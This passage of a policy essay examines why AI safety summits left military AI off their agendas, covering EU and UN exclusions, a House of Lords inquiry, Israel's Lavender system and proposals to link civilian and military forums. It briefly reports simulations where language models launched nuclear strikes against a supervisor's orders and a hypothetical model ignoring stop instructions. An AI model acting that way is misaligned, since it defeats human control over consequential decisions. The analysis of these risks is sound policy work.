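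Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think that secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. They suggest that governments agree on common standards for testing AI weapons, such as how well a system must perform in unfamiliar surroundings, and that each government then test its own weapons with its own staff. A government could help write the standards without revealing what its weapons can do. Governments would find it harder to convince each other that a weapon had passed, and under this proposal they would largely have to trust each other's results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues hope an international body could eventually coordinate audits.

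The French found another way around the problem with their Military Talks in Paris, and the British could have done something similar in 2023.

In 2023 they also had few established forums to leave the subject to, especially for uses such as intelligence and planning. REAIM had met only once, and the General Assembly did not take up military AI as a whole until 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Even then, Bruun and colleagues count only 31 states that sent the secretary-general their views on military AI, compared with 73 that had sent views on autonomous weapons a year earlier.

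### The same exclusion in European and UN texts

Governments have excluded military AI from many other agreements, so its absence from Bletchley looks fairly ordinary. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Legislators kept this exclusion when they amended the Act in 2026, as the current text of *Article 2* shows.

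The word "exclusively" matters when a system has two uses. Under the recital, a company that sells the same image-recognition system to the police and the army must comply with the Act because policing is one of the system's purposes, but the army's own use remains excluded. If the army lends a purely military system to rescue workers after an earthquake, the system comes under the Act because of the rescue work. If the army buys a system marketed only for civilian use, the army's use is excluded, whether or not it modifies the system.

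The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (quoted in SecurityWeek). The drafters took this wording from the organisation's Statute, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The European Commission (2025) gave the same explanation when it proposed that the EU join the convention. The drafters added that international law still covers military AI.

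A separate clause lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security from the convention. It has drawn more criticism than the defence clause because a government can describe many things as national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, calls it a "blanket exemption". The convention still covers a system's ordinary uses, even if the system also has security uses.

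Two UN texts from 2024 exclude military use in nearly the same words. The General Assembly's March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines such systems as those "in the non-military domain". That September, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments limited a broad set of promises about digital technology to what they would do "in the non-military domain".

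Diplomats made the exclusion stricter in 2025 while negotiating the rules for the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. In the second draft, which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 4 June, they mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. Three weeks later they added that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. By 17 July they had extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted that version on 26 August, and its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) states that those activities "are limited to the non-military domain".

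Under the June wording, the panel's forty scientists might have argued that a resolution about civilian AI still left them free to publish a brief on how armies use the same models. That argument is very hard to make under the August wording. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change.

States have also excluded civilian AI from a military text. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, adopted in December 2024, specifies that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". This is good evidence that many of them wanted to divide the work between forums, since they could have excluded military AI from the civilian texts without addressing it elsewhere.

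Still, the legal reasons do not apply to the AI summits. The Council of Europe's Statute forbids it to deal with defence, and EU members have kept responsibility for national security. The summits have no statute, and each host chooses the agenda. The General Assembly can discuss military affairs and often does, so its members chose to separate military from civilian AI. The UN texts also came after Bletchley, so they cannot have been a model for it. At most, British officials could have followed the European practice, but they would have needed their own reason to do so.

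The European Commission has meanwhile begun to combine civilian and military AI when it promotes the technology. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, defence is one of 11 sectors where it wants to speed up AI adoption. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's habit of governing civilian and military AI separately. However, the strategy is about using more AI, and the AI Act still excludes military uses.

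### Protecting civilian research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a non-diplomatic reason for separation. They argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI, so an army can easily adopt what a university laboratory has published. This tempts governments to control the laboratory, and they may delay its publications, restrict its researchers' travel or limit what it can share abroad. Governments already restrict exports of AI hardware, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect similar limits on software and algorithms.

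They also worry about military money and staff inside civilian institutions. They cite proposals by the US Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, to place military AI research centres in universities, and China's policy of merging civilian and military research. If a department joins such a programme, security officials may have a say in what it publishes, whom it hires and which foreign partners it works with.

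Military use could also make civilian data centres lawful targets. Under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre that runs a model for both hospitals and an army, or even to the people who built the model.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want universities and companies to publish their own rules for keeping civilian research independent. The rules would require them to disclose military funding and to keep civilian staff, models, infrastructure and budgets separate from military ones. Students would join classified projects only if they clearly chose to, and review boards like those for biosafety could assess a project's military implications.

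This reasoning could also apply to the summits. At Bletchley, governments set up an international scientific report on AI safety, and its value depends on researchers from rival countries sharing what they know. If the same governments were also negotiating limits on each other's weapons, they might be more careful about what their scientists said, and security officials might want to approve it first. A dispute about drones could then make it harder to reach an agreement on testing chatbots.

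That extension is speculative, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not make it. They want universities and companies to separate civilian work from military work, but they also want civilian AI researchers to help regulate military AI, and they complain that those researchers have been "largely isolated from military governance conversations". They call for bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions or gives orders to soldiers, and for a voluntary international body to set standards for AI weapons. Leading AI researchers already attended the AI summits, so keeping military use off the agenda would, if anything, prolong the researchers' isolation. A government could accept all of the paper's recommendations and still put military AI on the programme.

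### Did the split give governments a free hand?

A suspicious reader could say these arguments are excuses, and that governments left out military AI to avoid restrictions on their armies. Some evidence supports this. Jones thought Britain's arms industry would help keep the subject off the agenda. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI that mainly called for more scrutiny of its risks. One passed by 166 votes to 5.

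The charge is most convincing for the European laws, because they are binding and an exclusion removes real duties. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal site, criticises the AI Act's security exception as contrary to earlier EU case law. It also points out that EU data protection law still applies to many of the excluded systems, though it does not apply to those that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. A European army's targeting system, used abroad, could easily be one of these.

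At the AI summits, by contrast, leaving out military AI did little to protect governments' freedom to act, because the declarations are not binding. A government could have endorsed a paragraph on military AI at Bletchley and carried on as before, and the laws of war applied to its army either way. The omission spared governments awkward questions in front of companies, researchers and the press, and perhaps pressure to make a stronger promise later.

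The hosts' behaviour elsewhere also counts against the charge. Britain, South Korea and France all signed the REAIM declaration in A Coruña, and at the time of Bletchley the United States was asking other governments to endorse its own Political Declaration on military AI. Both texts were modest and voluntary, but a government that simply wanted to avoid the subject would have had no reason to promote them.

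The charge fits Russia and the current American administration better, but the AI summits' agenda does little to explain their freedom from international rules on military AI. France did not invite Russia to the Paris summit. The United States has resisted international rules for civilian AI as well. Bruun and colleagues report that in September 2025 it rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, which cannot discuss military AI, on the grounds that central control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

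## The case for putting military use on the summit agenda

Critics of handling military AI on a separate track argue that governments cannot claim to be addressing AI's gravest risks while leaving out armies. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* says that no use of AI has higher stakes than life-or-death decisions in war, yet the AI safety conversation "remains silent" about this use. The institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, sees grounds for a moratorium on military AI until someone can show that the systems are safe.

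Few of these critics ask for military AI to be put on a summit agenda. Most want a treaty, export controls or stricter engineering tests, and cite the summits as evidence that governments have the wrong priorities. Their criticism can therefore be fair even where a summit would have been a poor remedy.

### The House of Lords and the Ministry of Defence

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee heard 35 witnesses and reported on 1 December, a month after the Bletchley summit. Its members were not hostile to the armed forces. *Proceed with caution* (2023), a commentary by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, describes them all as being at the core of Britain's political and military establishment.

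The Lords committee called the Bletchley summit "a welcome initiative, but it did not cover defence", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. Governments at the summit had declared that they would work together for AI that is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe, and the committee insisted that Britain include AI in autonomous weapons in that aim. In a separate recommendation, the committee described the declaration as aspirational but a start, and encouraged the government to apply the declaration's principles to defence.

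That request concerned British policy, not the next summit. In international talks, the committee wanted a swift agreement on lethal autonomous weapons that would prohibit any system unable to comply with humanitarian law. It also wanted Britain to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The government preferred to confine talks on autonomous weapons to the CCW expert group. According to Drone Wars UK, the peers found this "surprising" because the group had achieved nothing substantive in the previous year.

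Ministers replied on 21 February 2024 in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024). They considered the Bletchley principles "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI, because both call for human-centric, trustworthy, safe and responsible systems. When the ministry next revised its AI policy, it would "examine options for applying the principles more explicitly". It would also keep working with the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI, which is a different task from testing the ministry's own systems.

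The shared vocabulary proves little, since almost any government would call its military AI safe and responsible. These words begin to constrain a defence ministry only when it defines what counts as safe, for example by limiting how often a targeting model may mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle. The ministry did promise something more concrete, a manual called *Dependable AI in Defence* that would set out who is accountable for an AI system and what they must report.

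The government refused most of what the committee wanted on weapons. It argued that humanitarian law already regulates new weapons effectively, and it called the CCW group "the most appropriate international forum". It would not even adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Officials feared that campaigners would treat any definition as the first step towards a ban, which they described as a threat to British defence at a time when Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

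The British government would not define autonomous weapons at home because it feared where a definition might lead, so it was unlikely to propose limits on them as a summit host. If British officials had put these weapons on the Bletchley programme, they would probably have defended the existing law and referred everyone to the talks in Geneva. Other delegations could have pressed them, but the British were chairing the meeting and writing the summary.

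The peers debated the government's reply on 19 April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, shows that the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, repeated that Bletchley had not covered defence. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the reply "tepid". Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative member, came closest to asking for a change of agenda. She congratulated the government on Bletchley and said she hoped weapon systems would "be part of the conversation at future summits". The Earl of Minto, answering as defence minister, did not respond to this but repeated that the CCW group was the right forum. He said that a swift treaty on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries".

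Minto reasoned that states which ignore the law would use a treaty's definitions to hold back states which obey it. Other speakers gave him some support. The Earl of Erroll recalled that Britain had joined the convention against cluster munitions while one or two serious powers, including an ally, had stayed out. Earl Attlee said that in Ukraine each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their operators. He thought an army fighting for its country's survival would let its drones choose their own targets rather than lose the use of them.

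These are serious objections to a treaty, but they are much weaker against a non-binding summit declaration. Minto could have welcomed Hodgson's suggestion without conceding anything on a treaty. He did not address it, so it is unclear from the debate whether the government had a reason for keeping weapons out of later summits or had not considered the idea.

A sentence about armed forces in the Bletchley Declaration might have helped the peers question the Ministry of Defence. Within a month of the summit they were quoting the declaration to the ministry, which could answer that its own principles were similar. If the declaration had said, for example, that governments should test military systems before using them, the committee could have asked which systems the ministry had tested and how. Such a sentence would not have changed any other country's conduct, so helping one parliament question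 its government is probably the most realistic benefit of including it.

It is unclear whether the ministry ever examined its options for applying the Bletchley principles. The promise was modest enough that officials could have kept it without publishing anything, and the government that made it left office in 2024. Its successors have expanded military AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. In September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Current plans allocate more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

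Cole and Wilkinson still call for mandatory testing and for openness about how the armed forces introduce these systems. Their appeal suggests that any changes since 2024 have fallen short of what the peers wanted, but it is not evidence that the ministry broke its promise.

### What campaigners objected to

Lisvane credited the government's reply with "constructive intent", but the campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony*, called it a public relations document for policies the ministry had already chosen. The group also complained that Britain discussed military AI mainly with NATO members and other allies, who needed little persuading.

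That complaint is a fairly good argument for using the summits, because China was at Bletchley. But the group went too far when it wrote that Britain had made no effort to engage countries with different views. British diplomats sit in the CCW group with Russia and China, and the UK Government reply mentions draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain co-sponsored there in March 2023. The peers were fair to say that these efforts had achieved little.

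Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly it was "telling" that the summit had "explicitly ruled out" military applications, which he considered the most harmful uses imaginable. The British introduction paper was less explicit, but Burt was right that the programme left them out.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raised a different objection in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*. She complained that the vague word "responsible" had replaced serious ethical argument, and that Western governments use it to set themselves apart from supposedly irresponsible rivals and to dismiss their critics. If she is right, a paragraph on military AI full of such words might have made matters slightly worse by giving governments another text to cite in their own favour.

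### Lavender and the Seoul summit

The critics' main example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas. In June, a month after the Seoul summit, Megivern used the case in *The Era of AI-Generated War Crimes* to argue that governments at the summit had ignored "the elephant in the room". Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, also published her article.

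As she describes it, Lavender used mass surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, officers used it to look for senior Hamas members and checked its suggestions against other intelligence. Afterwards Israel treated every Hamas operative as a target, and Lavender produced a list of 37,000 people. Israeli and American intelligence had estimated before the war that Hamas had 25,000 to 30,000 militants. If those estimates were right, at least 7,000 people on the list were not militants.

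Some soldiers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender flagged and called off the attack if the target turned out to be a woman. The Israeli army replied that Lavender is an analytical tool that does not make decisions, and that its forces act within international law.

Megivern's case supports the criticism that governments met to discuss severe harm from AI and passed over harm that had reportedly already happened. Her broader conclusion, that the whole effort to make AI safe will be ineffective unless governments also regulate military AI, is too strong. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen works equally well whether or not an army uses Lavender.

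A session in Seoul would probably not have restrained Israel. That September, Israel attended the second REAIM summit, which was entirely about military AI. The resulting blueprint stressed human oversight and risk assessment, and Israel did not endorse it. Neither did India or China, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). Carnegie Council (2024) reports that Chinese representatives at the summit expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, but privately. Delegates who raised the issue privately at a summit about military AI are unlikely to have spoken more openly in front of technology executives.

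Defenders of the split can add that Jones predicted this in his UKTN column. But the Carnegie Council article cautions against reading the roughly 30 refusals at REAIM as indifference, and the private Chinese remarks support this caution. An additional forum might have let worried governments speak again, even if they could not all agree on a text.

Megivern also proposes measures that do not rely on a summit. She wants governments to write "meaningful human control" into humanitarian law and to extend the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, to autonomous drones and machine-learning algorithms. Export controls could slow the spread of systems like Lavender but would not stop a state from using one it had built itself.

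Lavender may also not have belonged at a summit on frontier AI, because it scores people for one purpose and is not a general-purpose model. British officials had allowed for a few narrow systems at Bletchley, but they could reasonably have said that Lavender was outside the main subject, whoever was using it.

A related Israeli practice is a better example for the critics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Israeli forces have used foundation models, which are trained for general tasks, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. These models are notably less accurate in Arabic, and their output may feed into systems such as Lavender. A mistranslated phone call could therefore raise a man's score without the officer who sees it knowing why. Researchers at the summits already studied this kind of error in civilian models.

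More recent cases also show that a human check may give little protection. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school during the war with Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly selected the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it missed the mistake. They also report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. They don't mention a frontier model in either case, so the cases strengthen the argument for rules on military AI more than the argument for discussing it at a frontier AI summit.

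### The safety institutes and the companies

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works at Stanford University, criticized the new AI safety institutes in *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*, a Financial Times column from spring 2024. She found it remarkable that none of the institutes announced by Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada governed military AI. European law also excluded military AI, and much of the White House's executive order on AI did not apply to national security systems. She argued that democracies without binding rules for their own armies lack the moral authority to ask other countries for restraint.

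The institutes test models and do not make law, so they do not govern civilian AI either. Giving them a military role would have produced more tests, which could be useful, but not binding rules. In *AI and war*, a video commentary from the same period, Schaake wanted AI safety to include such rules, but summit declarations could not have supplied them either. Her argument about moral authority is really addressed to legislators in Brussels and Washington, who could have acted whatever was on the summit agenda.

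The summits might have had more influence on companies. According to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024, so the ban was still in force at Bletchley. Delegates could have asked OpenAI whether it meant to keep the ban, and asked other developers which military uses they would refuse. Public answers would have made it more awkward to change course a few months later, but probably would not have prevented it, because some of the governments asking were also potential customers.

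### Safety engineering and "AI safety"

If the summits had taken up military AI, delegates would have discussed it in the language of AI safety, and Khlaaf and Myers West think this language is itself dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked on risk assessment at OpenAI, and both work at the AI Now Institute. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and weakened their meaning, and are now offering the weaker versions to armed forces.

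Safety engineers begin with the amount of harm a society is willing to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West take this approach from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr recommended that nuclear power cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which is similar to the risks of daily life. Engineers then set requirements for particular systems. On one common scale, a safety function that is needed 100,000 times may fail 1,000 to 10,000 times at the least strict level and 1 to 10 times at the strictest.

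The engineers must then write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to arrive at a target, when the target has to come first. They also object to company claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has said how many deaths that means or how small the chance of it must be.

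They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. This can uncover faults, but it cannot establish that a model is reliable enough for a particular military job. General tests of ability have the same limitation. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. A commander can learn little from a model's score on a set of puzzles about how well it will identify targets in a city at war.

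The practical danger is that an officer responsible for managing risk sees a supplier's "safety case", assumes it meets the military standard, and approves the system. Khlaaf and Myers West believe defence institutions have already moved towards this. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence, but it concentrated on their general capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West see a similar approach at Britain's AI Security Institute.

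Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI at the forefront of the discussion about AI safety, so their argument counts against leaving it off the summit agenda. But it also counts against the easiest way of adding it, which was to extend the companies' existing promises to military systems. The companies and safety organisations they accuse of loosening standards had a prominent place at the summits, and at Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks themselves. If that promise had covered military systems, a supplier might have ended up deciding how many wrongful deaths were acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want such decisions made by bodies that bring together legislatures, courts and civil society, so by their reasoning a careless military session could have been worse than none.

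This conflicts less than it seems to with the wish of Simmons-Edler and colleagues to have AI researchers help regulate military AI. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Researchers could measure a targeting model's error rate, and a parliament could decide what rate to allow. A summit would have been a reasonable place to compare ways to measure such error rates, as long as nobody treated the result as permission to use the weapon.

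Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss the laboratories' worries about dangerous capabilities as speculative. Cole and Wilkinson cite a September 2026 report in which Anthropic describes various actors using AI for cyberattacks, weapon development and influence operations. Governments need tests for that kind of misuse, even though passing them does not make a model fit for a battlefield.

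The established military standards also protect people only if defence ministries enforce them. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf points out that the US Defense Department halved its office for operational testing while starting new projects with commercial frontier models. She took this as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the checks it had used since the 1980s. Defence officials can evidently weaken their own standards even when AI summits leave out military use, which is a good reason for outsiders to watch them. However, a paragraph in a summit declaration probably would not have prevented the cuts to the testing office.

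## The case for keeping two tracks and linking them

Some people who follow both subjects would keep the forums separate but have each draw on the other's work. At the second REAIM summit, in September 2024, Kenneth Payne of King's College London suggested that the debates on military AI and on existential risk had run separately. He thought they might soon converge, because governments face immediate and existential dangers at the same time. Brianna Rosen, who sat on a panel with him, reported the remark in *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), a Just Security podcast interview.

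The two tracks have had little contact so far. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI mentions the Bletchley Declaration among related initiatives, but a useful link would also share findings. If a safety institute found that a leading model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop when it works alone on long tasks, an army about to build that model into a planning tool would want to know. Likewise, an army that discovers its model garbles a dialect in intercepted calls has evidence that civilian researchers could use.

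Governments could build such links in at least six ways.

| Link | What would pass between the tracks | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Military session at an AI summit | Test methods, and armies' experience of using models | The host government |
| Defence observers in the network of safety institutes | Test methods and some results | The network's members, and companies that give them access to models |
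| Shared scientific assessment | Findings on what models can do and how they fail | The governments that commission it |
| Frontier-model item at REAIM or in the General Assembly's military talks | Findings and companies' promises | The REAIM host, or two-thirds of the Assembly |
| UN body for both subjects | Rules, findings and warnings | Two-thirds of the Assembly and, in practice, the leading AI powers |
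| US-China talks on both subjects | Promises, and warnings about accidents | The two governments |

### Bringing the two groups together

The French Military Talks in Paris partly met Baroness Hodgson's hope that later AI summits would discuss weapons. Sofia Romansky of HCSS left the talks thinking that a common language for AI's risks and opportunities was emerging despite the rivalry between governments. She wanted the next discussions to address practical questions, such as who is responsible for a military AI system and in what circumstances.

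A host can arrange a session like this without asking anyone, so it is the easiest of the six links. It would do more good if the host also made sure the session's conclusions reached the main meeting. It is not clear that the French did this. Switzerland has an advantage for June 2027 because many of the diplomats who work on autonomous weapons are already in Geneva.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), the fullest plan for the summits' future, recommends a narrower programme. A core group of governments would concentrate on the most advanced AI, while a wider group would discuss its public benefits. The 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese researchers and a Google DeepMind employee, though not all of them agree with every recommendation. They warn that adding other subjects could entangle the summits in broader disputes, but they also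 want regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes, by sharing information and coordinating meeting dates.

None of their six recommendations mentions military AI, but the same modest methods would work with REAIM and would involve many of the same governments. The core group they suggest includes the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have each hosted a REAIM summit.

The idea of admitting defence observers to the network of safety institutes seems to have no prominent backer, but it has some practical appeal. Early in 2025 the network consisted of nine countries and the European AI Office. One of the nine was Kenya, which will host REAIM in April 2027. Kenyan officials could therefore bring the institutes' test methods to the Nairobi summit without any new agreement.

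Including defence officials in the network itself would be riskier. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues worry that it would feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. If American and allied defence ministries joined, Beijing might see the network as a military alliance. The institutes could avoid this by publishing their methods and leaving defence ministries to apply them.

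### Sharing scientific findings

A scientific assessment could serve both tracks, since a model's weaknesses do not depend on who is using it. The UN's new scientific panel is the obvious body to write one. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge proposes that the panel support a system for identifying frontier risks and warning of them early. The most serious risks would be reported to senior government leaders.

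However, the General Assembly has limited the panel to non-military AI. The panel could warn that a model might escape human control while running a power grid, but it could not examine the same failure in a missile-defence system. To change this, states would have to renegotiate terms they tightened only in 2025.

Some researchers divide the subject the same way governments do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a risk report published in November 2026, calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but leaves them out, in keeping with its chosen research focus.

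A simpler arrangement would need no new mandate. Anyone can read the UN panel's reports, so diplomats discussing military AI could quote its findings on how reliably models follow instructions. It is less clear whether a panel member could brief them in person.

### Frontier models at the military forums

Military officials have done more than the AI safety summits' organisers to take up the other track's subject. REAIM's *Technical insight*, a programme page for the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, lists agentic AI (models that carry out tasks on their own) and artificial general intelligence among its topics. REAIM participants warn in the summit's final text, *Pathways to Action*, that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. They also support research on robustness and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

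Safety institutes already work on some of this. According to the World Internet Conference paper, their network has run a joint exercise to test AI agents based on language models. But the A Coruña organisers did not name the AI summits among the "parallel processes" REAIM should work with. They named the General Assembly's military talks, the CCW expert group and the Political Declaration, though the list ends with "etc."

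Vestner and Cleobury, writing for Just Security before the 2024 summit, hoped REAIM might unite governments that disagreed about global rules and encourage progress elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe it as a bridge between UN diplomats, who tend to discuss restrictions, and armed forces that are adopting AI. Both accounts concern the military track. An organiser who wanted to link REAIM to the AI summits could start by inviting the safety institutes to explain how they test agents.

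*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held before Bletchley, suggests that governments add confidence-building measures for foundation models to the Political Declaration. Such measures reduce the danger of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting what a country may own. The REAIM text from A Coruña recommends several for military AI, including exchanges of national policies, visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

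The declaration looks less useful for this than it did in 2023 because the United States has become less involved in such talks. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the training and assistance previously organised under the declaration. The General Assembly's exchanges on military AI are another possible venue. States, companies and scientists could all attend the first round in June 2026, and states had already named confidence-building measures and companies' compliance with the law as priorities.

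### A UN body, or a conversation between two powers

The World Internet Conference paper has the most ambitious institutional plan. It proposes a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that could set standards, respond to emergencies and eventually oversee binding conventions. Its main argument is about representation. According to UN figures it cites, seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 took part in none.

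The paper lists the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments directly before REAIM's texts, as examples of progress towards consensus. It also discusses loss of control in both civilian and military settings. A civilian failure might cut off energy or paralyse transport and finance, while autonomous weapons could mislead a government about an attack, escalate a local war or increase the danger of nuclear war.

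That pairing mostly disappears from the plan. The plan's list of UN bodies whose AI work needs coordinating includes the education, telecommunications and human rights bodies but none that deals with disarmament. The proposed platform might therefore reproduce the present split inside a larger organisation. A truly common body would also need governments to reverse a division they have written into several UN texts, and the United States has rejected even the civilian Global Dialogue.

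The Security Council is an exception because it already discusses both subjects. At a debate convened by South Korea in September 2025, members considered misuse and loss of control, the two risks Bletchley had focused on. South Korea used the same meeting to launch the Global Commission's report on military AI. Bruun and colleagues stress that the debate was meant only for an exchange of views.

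*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an international agency gradually out of the summits and the safety institutes. The institutes would first test models and agree on methods, which governments would turn into common standards at the summits. The agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Belfield bases the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose assistance, under its statute, must not "further any military purpose".

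Belfield quotes that clause but leaves it out of his own version of the mandate, which says only that nobody should develop or deploy frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". An agency with the IAEA's wording could not help an army adopt a model, whereas one with Belfield's might approve the model after a safety test. Leaving the clause out may be reasonable, since so many armies already use AI, but governments would have to decide which of the two agencies they were creating.

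The smallest possible forum would be talks between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2023 article in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged the United States to begin serious talks with China, the only other AI superpower. American and Chinese leaders have since agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could discuss civilian and military dangers together, but other countries would have no say, and a quarrel about trade or Taiwan could end the talks.

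### AI researchers and arms control

Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They think AI researchers give too much attention to superintelligence and too little to the military systems that companies are already building. Because diplomats lack the technical means to check these systems, Fujimoto and Benz ask researchers to take a leading role in arms control. This would link the tracks through people and methods, whatever governments decided about agendas.

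The paper's model is the Cold War. The United States first tried to preserve its nuclear lead over the Soviet Union. When the lead shrank, both countries built forces that could survive an attack and strike back, until neither could expect to win a nuclear war. They still sought an advantage through larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences, which made the balance so unstable that they negotiated limits. Fujimoto and Benz think a similarly turbulent history is beginning with AI.

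Those limits worked partly because inspectors could check compliance by taking measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the two carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely in a crisis. Interpretability research might one day provide one, but Fujimoto and Benz consider it too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

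The paper therefore calls for research into how rival governments can check each other's systems, and for help in agreeing which model weights, code, training data or logs to share. It also asks researchers to study how adversaries can cooperate, for instance by simulating negotiations, and to identify the point at which people have handed so much to military systems that they no longer control them.

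The paper illustrates why human control matters with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. He judged it a false alarm and did not follow procedure. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz conclude from this kind of case that a government might want its enemies to keep humans in charge of their weapons, even if it distrusts those humans, because the alternative could be worse.

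The paper is less persuasive about current models. In one experiment it cites, five language models played national decision-makers, and all escalated conflicts early on. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose serious violence or a nuclear strike. A later study of 12 models found cases of models launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if governments used such models in military applications. That conclusion goes too far, because these were simulations with models that developers have since replaced, and two governments could still agree to keep AI out of particular decisions.

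The paper discusses weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. AI also changes so fast that a treaty might be out of date before diplomats finished it. The treaty on biological weapons may be a closer parallel, because biology also has many private laboratories and mostly peaceful uses, and governments have never agreed on inspections. The nuclear example has also lost some force since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

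Analysts disagree about whether AI is too intangible to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz repeat the argument that it is digital and that advances can come from small laboratories. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, which inspectors could find. He estimated that by 2030 one training run might use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. But he admits that his case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and a finished model is much easier to copy than a missile.

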